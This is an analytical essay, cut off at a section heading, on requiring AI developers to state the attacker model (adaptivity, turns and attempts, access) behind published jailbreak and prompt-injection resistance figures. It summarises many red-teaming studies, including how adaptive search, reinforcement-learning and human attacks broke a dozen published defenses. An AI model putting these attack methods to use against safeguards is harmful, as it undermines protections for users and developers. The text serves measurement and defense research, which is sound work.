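# Requiring AI safety claims to state the attacker model they assume

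## What a safety figure measures and what the proposal would add

A safety figure measures how well an AI system resists misuse or manipulation. Developers publish such figures when they release a model, and customers, investors and officials use them to judge whether the model is safe enough for some purpose. Each figure comes from a test against one kind of attacker, and a more skilled or patient attacker would often produce a different number. Under the proposal, regulators or standards bodies would require developers to describe the attacker used in the test wherever they publish the figure.

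In 2026, for example, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent act against its user. When the model was operating a web browser, the attacks succeeded in 0% of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, a news story that drew on Anthropic's release document.

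A reader can't tell from the number alone whether the testers fixed their attacks in advance or rewrote them each time Opus 5 resisted, or whether they tried once in each scenario or a hundred times. Nor can the reader tell whether Anthropic had switched on the filters that surround the model in its products, or whether the testers knew how those filters work. The result is also subject to sampling error. If the scenarios were a random sample of browser attacks, with one try at each, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce zero successes in 129 about one time in twenty. The same story has a second figure for the same model, and both can be right. On a more general prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers got through 2.0% of the time once they had 15 attempts.

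Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, give an idea of how much the setting, the number of attempts and the protections matter. VentureBeat reported the extremes. In a restricted coding environment, the attacks failed every time across 200 attempts. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added protections. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without the protections and 57.1% with them. A headline writer could have reported any of these figures as the model's resistance to prompt injection.

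### The vocabulary of the tests

The other common attack is the jailbreak, a prompt or conversation that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection.

Testers look for both weaknesses by red teaming, which means playing the attacker. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used expert humans, outside testers and an automated search for jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time. A grader, either a person or a program, then decides whether each attack succeeded. Graders make mistakes. When one version of GPT-5.2 scored worse on a jailbreak test than its predecessor, OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to what looked like a real decline.

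Developers also put safeguards around the model, such as input and output filters or account suspensions. One model can have several sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduces two products with the same underlying model; Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. A safety figure for "the model" is therefore ambiguous. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), Wang, Knight and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained network) from the product people use and from the wider system, which includes monitoring and staff. They argue that testers should give more weight to the whole system, since a company that can detect and ban an attacker has defenses that the model alone lacks.

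Most of the figures first appear in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release.

### What an attack success rate estimates

The most common safety figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacker goals, that the grader counts as successes. These two shares can differ widely. Suppose testers make 50 attacks for each of 100 goals and succeed exactly once per goal. The attack success rate is then 2% if they count attacks and 100% if they count goals.

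Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates mostly describe goals, in spite of the name. They ask when anyone may compare two such rates, and to answer it they define an attacker model (they use the security field's term, threat model) with three parts:

- **Success criteria**, *s*: a rule for which responses to a given harmful request count as undesirable behavior.
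- **A distribution of goals**, *D*: the range of harmful requests that matter, and how much weight each one has.
- **Conditions**, *C*: the constraints, resources, information and other factors that govern the attack.

Together these fix the quantity that a tester wants to know. Call it α: the probability that an attack succeeds by the standard *s*, for a goal drawn at random from *D* and pursued under *C*. Nobody observes α directly. A tester picks some number *n* of goals to stand in for *D*, appoints a grader to stand in for *s*, runs the attacks, and reports

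attack success rate = (goals on which the grader sees a success) / *n*.

That is an estimate of α, and α belongs to the system and the attacker model jointly. Change the conditions and there is a new α to estimate, though nobody has touched the system. (Chouldechova and colleagues work this out for attacks made through prompts. They set aside attacks that use the model's weights, which they say need a different setup.)

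They illustrate this with a medical example. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the doctors counted survivors after three years in both groups, the difference is evidence for the new treatment. If they counted after two years for the new treatment and three for the standard one, it is very weak evidence, because patients on the new treatment had a year less in which to die. Enrolling more patients would not help, because it would only give more precise estimates of two rates that cover different periods and should not be compared.

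Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-cited AI paper had compared two jailbreak methods after giving one of them far more attempts. In that 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2, while a leading rival method succeeded on 31%. For their own method, they drew 392 responses to each request and graded the most promising one, but the rival got only one response per request. The gap could come from a better method or from the extra attempts.

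Readers of this year's release documents could make the same mistake with the prompt injection figures for GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5, which come from different tests. OpenAI reported a score of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol in its own testing. If that score is the share of attacks resisted, 2.87% succeeded. The 2.0% figure for Opus 5 is for 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show which model is more resistant.

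Two systems can sometimes be ranked even if they were tested under different conditions. For example, if one system fails less often when attackers get 15 attempts than another does when they get one, on the same goals and with an equally reliable grader, then the first is more resistant, because the extra attempts could only have raised its failure rate. Readers can draw that conclusion only if both developers state how many attempts they allowed.

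Chouldechova and colleagues require both that the quantities being compared are comparable and that the rates are valid measurements of them. A grader that errs more often on one system's answers than on another's can create a difference where none exists. Stating the conditions in full would therefore expose many bad comparisons, but it would not make the remaining ones sound. Their literature review does give a practical reason for disclosure at publication. They often found the definition of the rate ambiguous and the code for computing it missing, and they judged that such problems were often impossible to correct later unless the testers had kept very detailed logs.

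### The proposal

The proposal would attach three fields to every published safety figure.

- **Adaptivity.** Did the testers use a static attack, fixed in advance and not changed in response to the system, or did they act as an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the system responds or how its defense works?
- **Turns and attempts.** A turn is one message from the attacker and the reply to it. An attempt is one complete try at a goal and may hold one turn or many. The developer would state the number allowed of each.
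- **Access level.** What could the attacker reach, on a scale that runs from a public chat window to the model's weights, and which safeguards were on?

A safety figure and its attacker model can fit on one line of a table, as in this invented example: "2% of goals reached; adaptive attacker who knew how the input filter works; up to 10 turns per attempt and 15 attempts per goal; public interface, all safeguards on."

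All three fields belong to the conditions *C* in the definition above. They leave out the success criteria and the goals, and whether a rule can do without those is a serious question about the proposal. The fields also cover only some of the conditions. Wang and colleagues list what a tester has to settle before calling an attacker realistic, including the attacker's motives, the number of malicious users, their computing power and whether they know which model they face. Limiting the rule to three fields is justified only if those fields greatly affect the figure and a developer already knows the answers when the test ends.

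People who favor "stating the attacker" may have different duties in mind. The mildest is a disclosure duty, which would let the developer test against any attacker, even a weak one, as long as it says which. A testing duty would have the regulator prescribe the attacker. A performance duty would set a score that the system must reach.

Disclosure takes little effort and lets developers match the test to the product, since a realistic attacker for a chatbot may be irrelevant to a coding agent. But it also lets them publish a good score against a weak attacker and relies on readers to notice. A testing duty would address that problem and make figures from different companies much easier to compare. However, a public body would have to choose the attacker and keep the choice current, and developers would learn to defend against that attacker in particular. A performance duty would have the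 same difficulty because it also needs a specified attacker. Without one, a developer required to keep attack success below 1% could comply by testing against amateurs.

A private project comes closest to the stricter versions. The research organization FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers could break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them. In practice, the test prescribes an attacker, though no developer has to submit to it. FAR.AI also published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", which sets a floor by listing defenses that other developers already run. A system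 could meet that standard without reaching any particular score.

### "Declare and Justify"

*Declare and Justify*, a 2024 paper by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a direct forerunner of the disclosure idea. It concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or designing biological weapons. Developers infer from such tests that a model is safe if the testers could not get it to perform certain tasks. Barnett and Thiergart objected that this inference needs several assumptions that developers seldom state. The testers must have thought of every relevant route to harm, failure at the test task must imply failure at the real one, and the testers must have drawn out everything the model can do.

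Tests of resistance rely on the same reasoning. When testers fail to break the system, the developer concludes that others will fail too, which follows only if the others are no stronger than the testers. Barnett and Thiergart come close to the idea behind the access field when they suggest that testers may need more access than the public gets, for example a version of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further.

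They asked for much more than three fields. Developers would publish and justify their assumptions, outside experts would review the justifications, and regulation could halt development if the justifications proved inadequate. They thought developers could potentially justify assumptions about misuse by people, but that assumptions about AI systems acting on their own were often impossible to justify currently. They would also let developers withhold information that might alert malicious actors to a new route to harm. This concern applies to attacker models too, since a detailed account of how successful attempts worked might help an attacker, although a statement such as "up to 15 attempts" would not.

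The present proposal would still require developers to declare their assumptions, but it drops most of the requirement to justify them. Some developers have voluntarily gone further than declaring assumptions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misaligned models as numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient", which is close to the first assumption on Barnett and Thiergart's list.

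### Who uses the figures

Developers act on safety figures. OpenAI changed how readily GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol refuse high-risk requests after its tests showed a decline in jailbreak resistance, according to the system card as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Corporate security teams need the figures to decide where they can let an agent work; for Opus 4.6, the sensible answer would differ between the coding environment and the graphical interface. Investors see the figures too. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published GPT-6 Sol's score of 97.13% in a report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* ("OpenAI: GPT-6 shows stronger resistance to jailbreak attacks"). If regulators tie permission to release a model to test results, as Barnett and Thiergart expect they may, the figures will have legal consequences.

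A rule that applies only to published figures would not cover safety claims made without numbers, which are the only ones many readers see. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks and prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate for either and leaves the details to the full system card.

When a safety figure is reported without its test conditions, the missing conditions can determine what its readers should do. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of several variants of the model that shared one checkpoint, a saved state of the trained network, but had different safeguards. On a set of requests about evading biological screening, an early variant with the external filters disabled rarely refused, while every variant with full production safeguards refused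 every request. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters. If SecureBio had tested only the production version, it would have reported perfect refusal, and that test would have given OpenAI no reason to fix the underlying model.

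## Adaptivity: whether the attacker responds to the defense

Testers get their attacks in several ways, so a yes or no in the adaptivity field would omit a lot. The table lists five, roughly from weakest to strongest, and what a tester would have to record to show which one produced a figure.

| Attack | How it works | What the tester must record |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Testers send attacks from an existing collection and ignore the replies. | The collection and its date |
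| Transferred attacks | Testers tune attacks on other models, then send the finished attacks to the system under test. | The models they tuned on, and whether they used the same test tasks |
| Automated search | A program sends an attack, reads the reply, revises the attack and tries again. | The program, the model that drives it and the feedback it receives |
| Attacks built around the defense | Testers study how the defense works and design the attack to get past it. | What they knew, and what they changed because of it |
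| Skilled people | Experts probe the system and improvise. | The number of people, their experience, their time and the information they had |

The first row follows *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which defines static attacks as fixed templates "that do not observe the deployed defense". The third row ranges from a program rewriting a prompt a few times to testers training an attacking model against one particular target. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) places that training method at the most adaptive end of the spectrum.

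The order is only approximate, because a skilled person can also write a very good static attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report on FAR.AI's test, compared 1,000 static attacks that a program combined at random with 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together by hand. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks and 385 of the expert's 500 worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of misuse. A form that offered only "static" and "adaptive" would label both sets "static".

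### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations attacked 12 defenses that others had built to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of the papers introducing these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

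Top conferences had earlier published defenses to protect image classifiers from subtly altered pictures, and other researchers regularly broke those defenses with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers overlooked this lesson when they turned to language models, and went back to testing defenses on fixed collections of old prompts.

They used four families of attack, all of which repeat the same loop: propose attacks, score them against the target, select the promising ones and update the method.

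- **Gradient-based attacks** calculate from the model's internals which changes to the text would help. The researchers found these unreliable and generally recommend the other three.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it when its attacks do well.
- **Search** keeps the best attacks so far and has a language model suggest mutations of them.
- **Human red teaming** took the form of an online competition with more than 500 participants.

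For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and checked the successes by hand to make sure the attack had beaten the defense and not just the grader.

| Defense | How it works | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted material | Above 95% |
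| RPO | Adds text to the prompt that discourages harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag attacks | Above 90% for each |
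| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret phrase | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defense |

Attack success rates rose most against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The success rate against MetaSecAlign on the same benchmark rose from a reported 2% to 96%. A buyer who saw only the static figures would have thought all three defenses nearly perfect.

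On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants succeeded 100% of the time. The 100% figure is for the participants collectively, so it doesn't measure how often one expert working alone would have succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately left computing power unrestricted because they wanted to know whether these defenses could be broken at all, so the paper does not show how hard any of them is to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours should not count as secure. That is a reasonable standard for a researcher who claims to have solved prompt injection. But a company that wants to know what a casual fraudster could manage can't learn that from a 95% success rate with unlimited computing power.

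The results also can't be used to rank the defenses. The researchers followed each original paper's test procedure, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best of the 12. In the tests against detectors, the search attack also received the detector's confidence score after each try, which a real product might well not reveal.

The jump from 1% to 95% has several causes, which matters more for a disclosure rule. The search attack used the target's replies and made many more attempts than a fixed list of prompts allows. The MELON result comes closest to isolating one factor, the attacker's knowledge of the defense. MELON depends on a hidden second run of the model. The same kind of search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the second run and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and the code, so knowing the defense added 19 points to an already high rate.

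### Static and adaptive attacks on newer models

Many of those 12 defenses were research prototypes, so a developer could fairly object that the results may not apply to a leading model in 2026. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful requests. The attacker could see only the models' text responses. An attack counted as a success if at least two of three judge models rated the answer as genuinely harmful.

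| Attack | Uses the target's replies? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises, such as encoding the request | No | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| One-shot persuasion | No | 3.67% | 0.54% |
| Iterative refinement of one prompt | Yes | 7.98% | 4.30% (partial run) |
| Tree search over many prompts | Yes | 11.51% | 6.10% |

This is the same pattern as in the earlier paper, on a much smaller scale. If Anthropic had published only the first row, Opus 4.8 would have looked about 64 times as resistant as it did under tree search.

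However, that ratio exaggerates the effect of adaptivity. Franco tried six disguises on each request and counted every try separately, but counted the whole tree search on a request as one attempt. The static attacks on Opus 4.8 produced 85 successes, so they succeeded on at most 85 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.1%. Tree search succeeded on 901, which is still at least 10 times as many.

Feedback may not explain all of the remaining difference. The tree search ran for up to three steps, and on Fable 5 the first step produced the largest share of the successes. In the usual form of this search, the program writes its first prompts before the target has replied, so feedback can't explain those early successes. A better explanation is that a language model wrote a new, plausible framing for each request, while the static attacks reused the same few disguises. Testers could settle the question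 by recording the step at which each attack succeeded.

A later edition of the report supports this reading. Franco replaced the three judges with five, required four of them to agree, and added a newer model, Fable 5.1. Under this stricter standard, tree search broke about 8.5% of requests on Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5, and 8.75% on Fable 5.1. One-shot persuasion, which is non-adaptive because it never sees a reply, broke only 0.42% on Fable 5 but 7.63% on Fable 5.1, nearly as many as the search.

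Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may account for part of that rise. The search on Fable 5.1 also used a different program to spot possible successes, and that program may have missed some. But if the result holds up, nobody can estimate the adaptive figure by multiplying the static one by a standard factor, because the ratio between the two changed greatly from one version of the same model to another.

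Two other features of this study limit what it shows about the models themselves. Franco tested them without Anthropic's full set of production safeguards, which would have lowered the attack success rates. Fable 5 also returned nothing in 44% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, and the study counted these empty responses as resistance. Among the attempts that drew an answer, tree search succeeded against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 at almost the same rate, 10.1% and 9.7%.

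Other measurements from 2026 are mostly consistent with this. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that stopped nearly all of a fixed attack failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares several defenses on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The most successful static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. But the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 known to be vulnerable, so the choice of cases could account for some of the gap.

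Some defenses have held up. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, trained agents on a deliberately varied set of prompt injections, then attacked them with live searches of up to 250 attempts per task. The attacks succeeded 0% to 10% of the time on the three open models tested this way. The model that wrote the attacks had only about 4 billion parameters, and a larger one might have done better. That is a good reason for the statement to name the attacking model as well as the method.

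*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the design of the system limits what injected text can do. Static attacks got through 6% of the time and could influence the model's answers, but no adaptive attacker authorized an action, even with an insider's full knowledge of the system. There were only 12 adaptive attempts, so on that evidence alone the true success rate could be as high as 22%. The stronger evidence is an exhaustive check of the rules that govern what the system may do. If a defense makes an action impossible regardless of the injected text, it matters much less whether the attacker adapts. Most published safety figures are for defenses that depend on a model recognizing an attack.

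### What counts as "adaptive"

Researchers disagree about what "adaptive" means. He et al. point out that machine-learning papers use it for an attacker who knows about the defense, while security specialists use it for one who refines the attack through repeated contact with the target. They suggest calling the first "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive".

An attacker can be defense-adaptive without being iterative-adaptive, or the reverse. Someone might read a technical paper about a filter, write one attack to get around it and never revise that attack. A program might revise its attack hundreds of times with no information that a filter exists. In the tests on MELON, the search was iterative-adaptive throughout, and it became defense-adaptive only when the researchers gave it information about how the defense worked.

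Timm and colleagues use the term "dynamic" instead of "adaptive" for methods that search repeatedly against the live target and change the attack according to its responses. Under their narrow definition, an attack is static if a language model rewrites a prompt once without seeing the target's reply. A multi-turn attack is also static if its follow-ups are scripted, because they would be the same whatever the target answered.

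FAR.AI left dynamic methods out of its test because of the cost, but notes that these methods can work especially well on the best-defended models, where static attacks often stop making progress. Its finding that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail therefore applies only to static attacks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses the word more broadly. Its section on "adaptive attackers" describes them as adversaries who refine their attacks "based on interactions with the model". The section's first test covers prompt injection against coding agents. The attacker is Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Anthropic had Shade optimize its attacks against an earlier set of models in 40 test scenarios, then transferred the attacker to the newest models, including Opus 5, and ran it on the same scenarios.

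Whether this test was adaptive depends on whose definition we use:

- **Timm and colleagues** would call it static if Shade had finished its attacks before it met Opus 5, because the search ran against other models. It would be dynamic if Shade went on revising them in response to Opus 5's replies. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario, but Anthropic does not state whether the later attempts depended on the earlier ones.
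- **He and colleagues** would ask the same question to decide whether it was iterative-adaptive. To decide whether it was defense-adaptive, they would also need to know whether Shade had any information about Opus 5's defenses, which Anthropic doesn't state either.
- **Nasr and colleagues** would probably not call it adaptive. They require an attacker who changes strategy to counter the particular defense, and Shade had tuned its attacks to other models.
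- **Anthropic's own definition** fits only if "the model" can mean an earlier model. If it means the one under test, the coding attacker qualifies only if it kept learning during the test.

Shade had practiced on the exact scenarios in the test, an advantage that Anthropic points out real attackers usually lack, so it would be unfair to call the test weak. Shade had adapted to the tasks, though perhaps not to the model. A fixed list of prompts from the internet would have been a much easier test, so calling Anthropic's test "static" would be misleading.

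But the choice of models for the tuning could affect comparisons. If Shade was tuned against Opus 4.8 and not Opus 5, that alone would make Opus 5 look better. There is some evidence that the improvement is real. In a test of agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, Anthropic optimized the attacker "directly against the test cases", and Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by a similar factor. Still, readers shouldn't have to compare two tests when one line about the tuning would answer the question.

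The same card contains a test that is adaptive in the security specialists' sense, and that Timm and colleagues would call dynamic, but it is in another chapter and isn't labeled adaptive. An attacking model tries to get Opus 5 to help with cyberattacks. It can make up to 400 calls, gets feedback when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anyone who searched the card for "adaptive" would find the transferred coding attack and could miss this test.

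A rule would have to settle at least three questions. One is whether an attacker counts as adaptive after tuning on an earlier model or on the test tasks, or only after adapting to the exact system that the figure describes. A safety figure is a claim about that system, so "adaptive" should mean adapted to it. Other tuning still deserves a mention, because it makes a test harder than a fixed list of attacks would.

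An attacker can know how a defense works without using that knowledge. He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defense, but the two live searches they ran are general-purpose methods that other researchers developed earlier. Nasr and colleagues criticize this practice of applying a standard attack without modifying it for the defense being tested. A developer could truthfully write "the attacker knew how the filter works" about a test in which that knowledge changed nothing. The rule should therefore require developers to state what the testers changed because of what they knew.

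The rule must also specify what counts as a response from the system. An attacker learns more from seeing whether a filter fired than from seeing only the model's answer, and more still from seeing the filter's score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of testing methods, recommends that reports of multi-turn tests state whether the attacker can observe such hidden signals. Cryptographers similarly define attackers, such as the chosen-ciphertext attacker, by what they may submit and what they get to see.

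Once these questions are settled, the rule would hardly need the word "adaptive". A developer could write a short factual statement, and readers could apply whichever definition they prefer. For the coding test, if Shade did not revise its attacks during the final run, the statement might read: "automated attacker, tuned on earlier models with the same 40 scenarios; no changes after contact with Opus 5; no information about its safeguards." A developer that runs its own tests will know all of this when the test ends, but one that buys its tests from an outside firm would have to ask for this information in the contract.

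## Turns and attempts: how much the attacker may try

An attacker needs chances to adapt, and testers count them in several units. Besides turns and attempts, they can count queries, meaning all the messages sent to a model, including those used to build and tune an attack before the scored test begins. They can measure other resources, such as computing power, new accounts and expert labor, in money and hours.

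A limit on turns leaves most of the attacker's budget unstated. One attacker with "up to 10 turns" might send ten messages and give up. Another with the same limit might hold 200 conversations of ten turns each, or 2,000 messages, after weeks of practice on a similar model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight published jailbreak methods against three small open models. One method used the model's internals to tune a string of text over 250 steps, with 512 candidates per step, so it could go through as many as 128,000 candidates before obtaining the single reply that was graded, which counts as one turn and one attempt.

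Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives budgets for its tests of the safeguards against cyber misuse, but it gives them in calls, hours and attempts, which can't be converted into one another. Anthropic limited its own automated attacker to 400 calls. The outside firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one task. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 16 hours and completed none. An automated attacker from Gray Swan made 150 attempts per task and also completed none. Trajectory Labs may have done better than 10a Labs because it had better testers or because it had about six times as long.

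Turns and attempts can be hard to tell apart. If Anthropic's attacker rewinds a conversation, a tester could count what follows as a new attempt or as more turns in the old one. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of multi-turn tests state the maximum number of turns and whether the conversation is reset between trials.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

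1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if *p* is 1% on every attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 400.

This formula can overstate a persistent attacker's success rate when applied to a published rate for single attempts, as the coding test of Opus 5 shows. Anthropic reports that 0.56% of Shade's 8,000 attempts (200 at each of 40 scenarios) succeeded when the model used extended thinking and had no added safeguards. If every scenario were equally hard and every attempt independent, Shade would have had a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in each scenario, and should have done so in about 27 of the 40. It did so in only 13, or 32.5%. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because under those assumptions a shortfall this large would occur in far fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

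A better explanation is that some scenarios are much harder than others. If 2% of attempts succeed in one scenario and none succeed in another, the average is 1%, and the formula predicts an 87% chance of at least one success over 200 attempts. But the first scenario would almost always be breached and the second never would, so the true share of scenarios breached is about 49%. Shade may also have repeated attacks that had already worked, which would add successes without breaching more scenarios. If it learned from its failures, that would have the opposite effect, making the formula's prediction too low.

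So neither of Anthropic's two figures determines the other. A rate of 0.56% means about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts. Those successes could all have come from one scenario or been spread across all 40. Conversely, if at least one attempt succeeded in each of 13 scenarios, the total could be anywhere from 13 successes (0.16%) to 2,600 (32.5%).

The same pattern appears in other tests of Claude models. The table adds Opus 4.5 results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the Opus 4.6 figures that VentureBeat reported. The Opus 5 rows are for the model with extended thinking and no added safeguards.

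| Prompt injection test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, indirect prompt injection benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% (11 of 129) |
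| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% (1 of 14) |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row. For Opus 4.5 it is nearly right at 10 attempts but far too high at 100, so a result for a few attempts is a poor basis for a claim about hundreds. The computer-use test is close to the extreme case, with about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeding, all in the same scenario. The coding test had almost the same success rate per attempt, but the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded was more than four times as large.

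"Attempt" also means different things in these rows. The indirect prompt injection benchmark builds on a public competition, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which people attacked AI agents. For the benchmark, participants attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios, and the organizers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across models. An attempt in the benchmark therefore uses an attack from this fixed collection, while an attempt in the coding test is a try by Shade. Anthropic charts the benchmark results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts, but its text gives only those for 1 and 15, which were 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

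The share of scenarios broken is the better guide when an attacker can keep attacking the same company's agent, and the success rate per attempt is better when the attacker gets a single try at each victim. The two rates can rank the same systems differently. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often per attempt with extended thinking than without it (7.14% against 6.21%), but broke fewer scenarios (7 of 14 against 9 of 14). Differences that small may well be noise, but a developer that may choose which rate to publish can choose the one that makes its system look safer.

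### One turn or many

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models. The single-turn test sent 1,024 prompts to each model. On average, 13.11% of single-turn attacks and 64.21% of multi-turn attacks succeeded.

The increase varied widely between models. The rate rose from 15.33% to 25.86% for Google's Gemma 3-1B-IT and from 6.35% to 54.20% for Microsoft's Phi-4. Gemma had the fourth-highest single-turn rate of the eight models but the lowest multi-turn rate. A buyer who saw only the single-turn figures would have had no reason to pick it as the most resistant to multi-turn attacks.

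The difference can't be attributed to the number of turns alone, though. A multi-turn attacker can also adapt each message to the previous replies, and a longer conversation produces more replies, any of which might be harmful. A fairer comparison would give the single-turn attacker as many separate prompts as the multi-turn attacker has turns.

Newer studies control for some of this. *MultiBreak* (2026) matched the harmful goals and found that success rose with the number of turns, although its single-turn prompts came from a different attack generator. *MT-JailBench* (2026) offers a way to compare multi-turn methods while holding fixed the number of turns, the retries, the strategies sampled and the grading. A developer would have to report those items to make its figure comparable with others.

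Extra turns may help only certain attacks. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorized payments. At the middle difficulty levels, one type of attack, mostly built on forged receipts, caused 1 unauthorized payment in 2,184 single-turn tries and 112 in 2,183 multi-turn tries. Extra turns made little difference to the other types. False claims of authority, for example, succeeded 5 times in 18,885 single-turn tries and 13 times in 17,666 multi-turn tries. *APort Vault* recommends reporting the effect of extra turns separately for each technique, because a few similar attacks can account for the entire average.

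Many successful "multi-turn" attacks succeed on the first turn. *PsychJail* (2026) trained an attacking model to hold conversations of up to five turns, but the median success came on the first turn against all four target models. The training rewarded early success, so later turns may still help other attackers. But a developer that described this test as "up to five turns" would mislead readers about how many turns the attacker needed.

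*ADVERSA* (2026) found something similar in a very small test that included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In five conversations with each, the attacker jailbroke Opus 4.6 twice and Gemini once, always in the first round. The attacker recovered from a refusal by changing its approach only once in the whole study. The attacker was also a language model, and it refused to write an attack in 3 of the 10 turns available against Gemini. A stated limit on turns would hide these refusals, so developers should report how many attacks they delivered as well as how many they allowed.

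Anthropic tested Opus 5 for election misuse with both single-turn requests and longer conversations. Through the developer interface and without a system prompt, the model gave a harmless answer to all 300 harmful single-turn requests. In a separate set of 120 conversations, where a simulated user escalated gradually, it behaved appropriately throughout in 91%. The nine-point difference does not measure the effect of extra turns, because the two sets had different tasks and standards for success, but it is a good reason not to present the 100% as a figure for conversations.

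### How the budget changes the result

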